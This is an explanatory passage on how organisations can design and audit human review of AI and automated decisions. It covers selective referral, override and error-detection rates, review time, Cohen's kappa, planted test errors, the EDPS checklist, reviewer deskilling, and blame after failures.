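If reviewing every output wastes effort or spoils good decisions, a deployer can focus human review on the cases that need it most. A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI tested this with 105,934 women. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. For the others, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

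*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The researchers designed the trial to check that the new method was no worse, so the 12% difference is weaker evidence that it is better. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with the model also found 29% more cancers without a higher rate of false positives, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

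At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI does not show what would happen if the model cleared women by itself. Full selective referral goes further: the model decides the cases in which it is confident and sends the rest to people. Suppose it is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases:

| Who decides | Right in the 800 confident cases | Right in the 200 uncertain cases | Total right |
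|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 776 | 120 | 896 |
| People decide everything | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| People decide only the uncertain cases | 776 | 150 | 926 |

In this invented example, referral is more accurate than both alternatives and saves most of the labour. It works because people do better than the model on the cases where the model's confidence is low. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the model would be right in about 90% of both groups and people in 87%, so referral would slightly reduce accuracy.

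Selective referral also leaves 24 confident errors unreviewed. These may fall mostly on one group, such as patients whose disease looks unusual, because the model's training data included few people like them. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases would help reveal such a pattern. The saving in labour may be smaller than it looks, since 200 difficult cases take longer to review than 200 ordinary ones.

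Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, warn that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and weakens their expertise. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is plausible, because a trainee who never sees ordinary scans may find it harder to recognise an abnormal one.

Another option is to divide the task so that the model and the person each do the part they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis did this. The average effect in those three was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a considerable loss.

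At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a model suggests candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and recruiters can assess these suggestions before searching for others themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies and found that this combination produced fairer candidate lists by gender than either the model or recruiters alone. But recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the vacancies where they did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The portal also does not know whom employers hired, so the study cannot show whether these lists led to better hires.

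A deployer can also keep the two judgements separate and combine them with a formula. For example, a radiologist and a model could each estimate the probability of cancer without seeing the other's answer, and software could average the two. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent judgements reliably produces gains. Averaging stops the radiologist from throwing away a good output, but also from acting fully on a decisive fact, such as an old injury that explains a shadow on the scan. It also makes it less clear who made the decision.

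### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A society may want a person to decide even when a model would make fewer mistakes. One reason is accountability. An appeal court can examine a judge's reasons, and a disciplinary body or the voters can remove a bad judge, but nobody can hold a model responsible in these ways. People who may lose their liberty or their children also have a claim to be heard by someone they might persuade. Some decisions also involve more than prediction. Even with a perfect forecast of reoffending, a judge would still have to decide how much punishment an offender deserves.

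A nominal reviewer serves none of these purposes. A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in an hour has listened to nobody and could give no reason for any of them except the score. Calling the recruiter the decision-maker may weaken accountability, because it directs blame away from the managers who chose the software and set the pace.

Model outputs can also change how accountable a decision-maker feels. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that this is consistent with judges having less to fear from a mistake when an algorithm has recommended the same decision.

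Public pressure can change how often people follow an algorithm's advice without helping them use it better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed.

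A legislature could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in return for a human decision, but it should know how large the loss is and whom it harms. In the mid-Atlantic city, those harmed included victims of crimes by people the algorithm would have kept in jail, and jailed defendants it would have released. A legislature could also hold an organisation liable for every output it acts on, which would provide some accountability without a reviewer in each case.

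A person must be involved to uphold the right to be heard, but they don't have to check every output. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims and 25 hours of an officer's time. The officer could spend 90 seconds on each claim. If software approved 950 claims and proposed to refuse 50, the officer could instead spend half an hour on each proposed refusal, listening to the claimant's explanation and checking it before deciding.

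## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are really checking?

A benefits office can give an officer half an hour for each proposed refusal and still not know whether the officer uses it. Asking people whether they check is little help. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Many of the employers in the recruitment report described earlier would probably have said the same. An organisation's own records are better evidence, but the figures that are easiest to collect are easy to misread.

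### Why 30 overrides can be worse than none

An override rate can look healthy even when reviewers miss most of the errors. Suppose a model returns 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers override 30. That 3% override rate shows that they aren't approving everything, but suppose only 10 of the 30 overridden outputs were wrong. The reviewers then corrected 10 errors, missed the other 40 and turned 20 right answers into wrong ones.

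The final count is 50 − 10 + 20 = 60 errors, ten more than if nobody had reviewed anything. Other teams could have had the same override rate and very different results:

| Who reviews the 1,000 outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The team above | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| A better team | 30 | 28 | 2 | 24 |
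| People who override at random | 30 | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 | about 77 |

The first team did much better than chance but still introduced 20 errors while correcting 10. With yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, however. If each corrected error would have done more than twice as much harm as each new one, the review was worth having.

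The error-detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, distinguishes these teams better. It is 20% for the first team and 56% for the better one. But it doesn't count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, so a team that rejected everything would score 100%.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The rate alone doesn't show whether the 5% they rejected were the wrong ones.

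Staff may also agree with a system because their managers want them to. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A target for overrides would create the opposite problem, since staff could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

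### Which files should an auditor open?

To find out whether review is helping, the organisation in the example needs to re-examine only the 30 overridden cases. When a reviewer accepts an output, the decision is the same as it would have been without review, so only overrides can add or remove errors. An auditor who found that 20 of the 30 overrides were mistakes would know that review had added more errors than it removed.

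Measuring the error-detection rate takes more work, because the auditor also has to look for errors among the 970 accepted outputs, which contain 40. A random sample of 100 would contain about four errors on average, but could easily contain one or eight. With one, the auditor might estimate that reviewers catch 50% of errors, and with eight, 11%, when the true figure is 20%. A larger sample, or several months of small ones, would give a steadier estimate. The auditor should also judge each case before seeing the output or the reviewer's decision, for the same reasons that a second reader should.

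The EDPS points out that a sample audit comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

The sample should also cover different outcomes, as the UK regulator's findings on recruitment show. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software rates applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, the red applicants receive a solely automated decision even though a person clicks the button. An auditor who opened only the files of successful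 applicants would miss this, because the manager reviewed those carefully.

The ICO's *Key findings* reports that the conflict between efficiency and proper review was most noticeable when employers rejected people. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. One of its examples is a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

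The regulator looked at procedures and did not study what happened to applicants, so it cannot say how many good candidates the software rejected.

### Seconds per case

The time spent on each case can show that a reviewer could not have checked it properly. The organisation should look at these times separately for each outcome, because an overall average can be misleading. If the hiring manager spends five minutes on each of 100 green applications and five seconds on each of 300 red ones, the average is 79 seconds, which describes neither group.

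ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the software was a simple sorting tool that used no AI. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, though a refusal could still leave a patient with the bill. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed.

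In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published a similar account of a military system called Lavender, which it said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that senior Israeli officers had debated whether recommendations from the military's AI systems received enough scrutiny.

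ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds came from internal company documents. The figure of 20 seconds came from anonymous intelligence officers, and no outsider has been able to compare it with the military's records. Both are useful as warnings, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds or examine the evidence against a person in 20 seconds.

A short review time is stronger evidence of poor checking than a long one is of careful checking, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. An organisation could time a few careful reviews to find out how long the work takes, then investigate decisions that took much less time. A record of which documents the reviewer opened would be more informative than the total time.

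### When two reviewers agree

An organisation can also give the same cases to two reviewers and count how often they agree. High agreement is less impressive than it looks when nearly every decision is the same. If two people each approved 95% of outputs at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

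If the two reviewers agreed on 92% of cases, kappa would be about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa may mean that one reviewer is careless, or that the organisation has never made clear what counts as a good decision.

A high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are checking, because two reviewers who always follow the model will agree perfectly. The organisation can compare agreement between pairs of reviewers who see the model's output with agreement between pairs who don't. If agreement is 75% without the output and 98% with it, the output is probably deciding most of the difficult cases. Some of the rise could also come from the output helping both reviewers reach the right answer, so the organisation still needs some cases with known answers.

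### Planting errors: the airport model

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an organisation places among real ones to see whether reviewers notice. The established model is airport security, where screeners search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives that almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns whether they caught it, and the system records their hit rate, the share of these images they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate is too low.

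The images are meant to improve attention as well as measure it, by making weapons appear more often. In the visual search experiment described earlier, people missed far more targets when few images contained one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not change reliably. The study found no clear difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller.

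Telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An organisation that shows "correct" each time a reviewer accepts a sound output may therefore be training them to accept the next one. It would be better to give immediate feedback on the planted errors and none on routine approvals.

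Making errors more common can lead reviewers to flag more correct outputs by mistake. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which only one of seven methods helped people find rare targets. That method inserted short bursts of cases with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Planting errors may work no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved.

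Planted errors must also resemble real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the weapon's position looked artificial or because no attacker would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

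The airport's average hit rate was 88%. Since unrealistic images should be easier to spot, screeners probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who score well also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

An office that reviews a model's outputs can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones its staff miss:

**Estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors caught**

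Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and find 40 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 50 and they missed ten. But if the planted errors were easier and reviewers catch only half of the real ones, there were 80 and they missed 40. It is therefore safer to copy mistakes the model has made than to invent them. With only 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 16 could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%, so it would be unfair to rank staff on one month's results. The test should also include outputs known to be right, to measure how many of them reviewers reject.

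### Protecting people from the test

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends regularly planting errors and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It recommends planting them only where this neither harms anyone nor makes the operators' work worse. A planted error in an X-ray image might delay a passenger by a minute, but a false fraud flag on a real claimant's file could stop the money they need for rent, and a wrong diagnosis in a real patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment if the doctor missed it.

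To test its reviewers, an organisation can put an invented person, or an old case with the identity removed, into the queue. It should never alter the output for a live case. The software should block any payment, letter or arrest that would result from the test, and reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided. A supervisor needs a list of the planted cases so that they can step in if a reviewer starts telephoning witnesses or calls a colleague away from a real patient. For agents that run commands, the harmful request should go to a copy of the system where it can't delete anything of value.

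Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. Otherwise they may feel tricked and start to suspect that any strange case is a test. Tests also delay real work, since a claimant waits half an hour longer when an officer spends that time on an invented case.

### What the European checklist asks for

The EDPS wrote its checklist so that EU institutions could assess their own oversight. It covers conditions that the measures above cannot create by themselves, but it does not test legal compliance.

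The first is time. Each operator should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while reviewing, and breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions. The checklist gives no figures, so an organisation has to work out its own limit. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a shift contains six hours of reviewing, the limit is 36 cases. A limit of 300 would also satisfy the wording of the checklist, but it would leave only 72 seconds per case, too little for a careful review.

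Operators should also be able to stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risking punishment. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority. An override, by contrast, changes only one decision. A caseworker who notices that the software has recorded zero income for five claimants in a row could override all five, but colleagues might be approving the same mistake on other files. An organisation could check whether operators really have this authority by asking when somebody last used it and what happened to them afterwards.

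For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently. It also recommends a set procedure for settling disagreements, including those between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. Without one, a reviewer who wants to finish the file may give way.

An organisation should reconsider its review procedure whenever the provider updates the system. It should rotate operators between tasks so that the work does not become automatic, and periodically test how well they decide without the system.

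The EDPS also warns in its checklist that a system has design faults if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, and that the organisation should not put it into use until they are fixed. Frequent corrections can therefore be a sign of a faulty system, even when reviewers are right to make them. Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They make 160 justified corrections in every 1,000 cases, which looks like a successful safeguard, but 40 wrong decisions still reach people. The reviewers' good work may also discourage the organisation from repairing the system.

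The checklist doesn't define "frequent", and the threshold should depend on how much harm an error does. The warning also shouldn't rule out a system that deliberately refers difficult cases to people. A model that decides 800 claims well and passes 200 to an officer is working as intended. The concern is a model that decides those 200 wrongly, so that the officer has to catch the errors.

### Can reviewers still do the job alone?

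Testing reviewers without the system matters because they may lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres where doctors began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. After its introduction, the software was used only on certain dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after it was introduced.

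Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the software arrived. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When the software was on, the rate was 25.3%, so detection did not clearly improve even with its help.

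The study does not prove that the software caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies, 1,382 in the second period compared with 795 in the first, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that this workload could explain the fall. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped to settle the question. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change noticeably either.

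*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the research on loss of skill inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software because they had got used to its help, which would be easier to reverse.

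An organisation can test its own staff without waiting for researchers to agree. Before introducing a model, it can ask staff to decide 50 old cases with known answers, then repeat the exercise every six months with similar cases and without the model. If scores fall, staff can practise unaided more often. Without the first test, the organisation will have nothing to compare later results with. Using old cases avoids the risk of turning off a useful aid for real patients.

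### Who answers when a check fails?

When a reviewer approves a wrong output, the reviewer's name is on the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who protects an automated system and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

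In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The EDPS notes that federal investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to keep the driver attentive. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was plainly in the wrong, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that rarely needed intervention, and research had long shown that people do this badly.

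Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same problem on a larger scale. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices, many of them wrong. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many did not review them properly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Disciplining those employees would not have changed the targets, so any replacements would have had the same incentive.

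The EDPS recommends that organisations respond to a failure by first analysing its underlying causes. After a missed alarm, for example, investigators would ask how many other alarms the operator had received that hour before asking why the operator missed this one. The reasons for this order are practical as well as moral. Staff who expect blame are less likely to report their own mistakes, and the organisation then loses the evidence it needs to find the next fault.

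This does not excuse everyone. A detective who leaves contrary evidence out of a warrant application has made a choice that the software did not force, and courts have rightly punished lawyers who kept filing invented cases after a warning. The organisation chose the system and set the pace of work, so it should correct the decision and pay the person harmed any compensation before it investigates itself.

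When the organisation does turn to the reviewer, it can ask whether a competent colleague would have made the same mistake under the same conditions. It can test this by planting a copy of the error in reviewers' work. If 15 of 20 reviewers miss it, the likely cause is the workload, the screen or the training. If 19 catch it, the organisation has a much better reason to look closely at the one who didn't.
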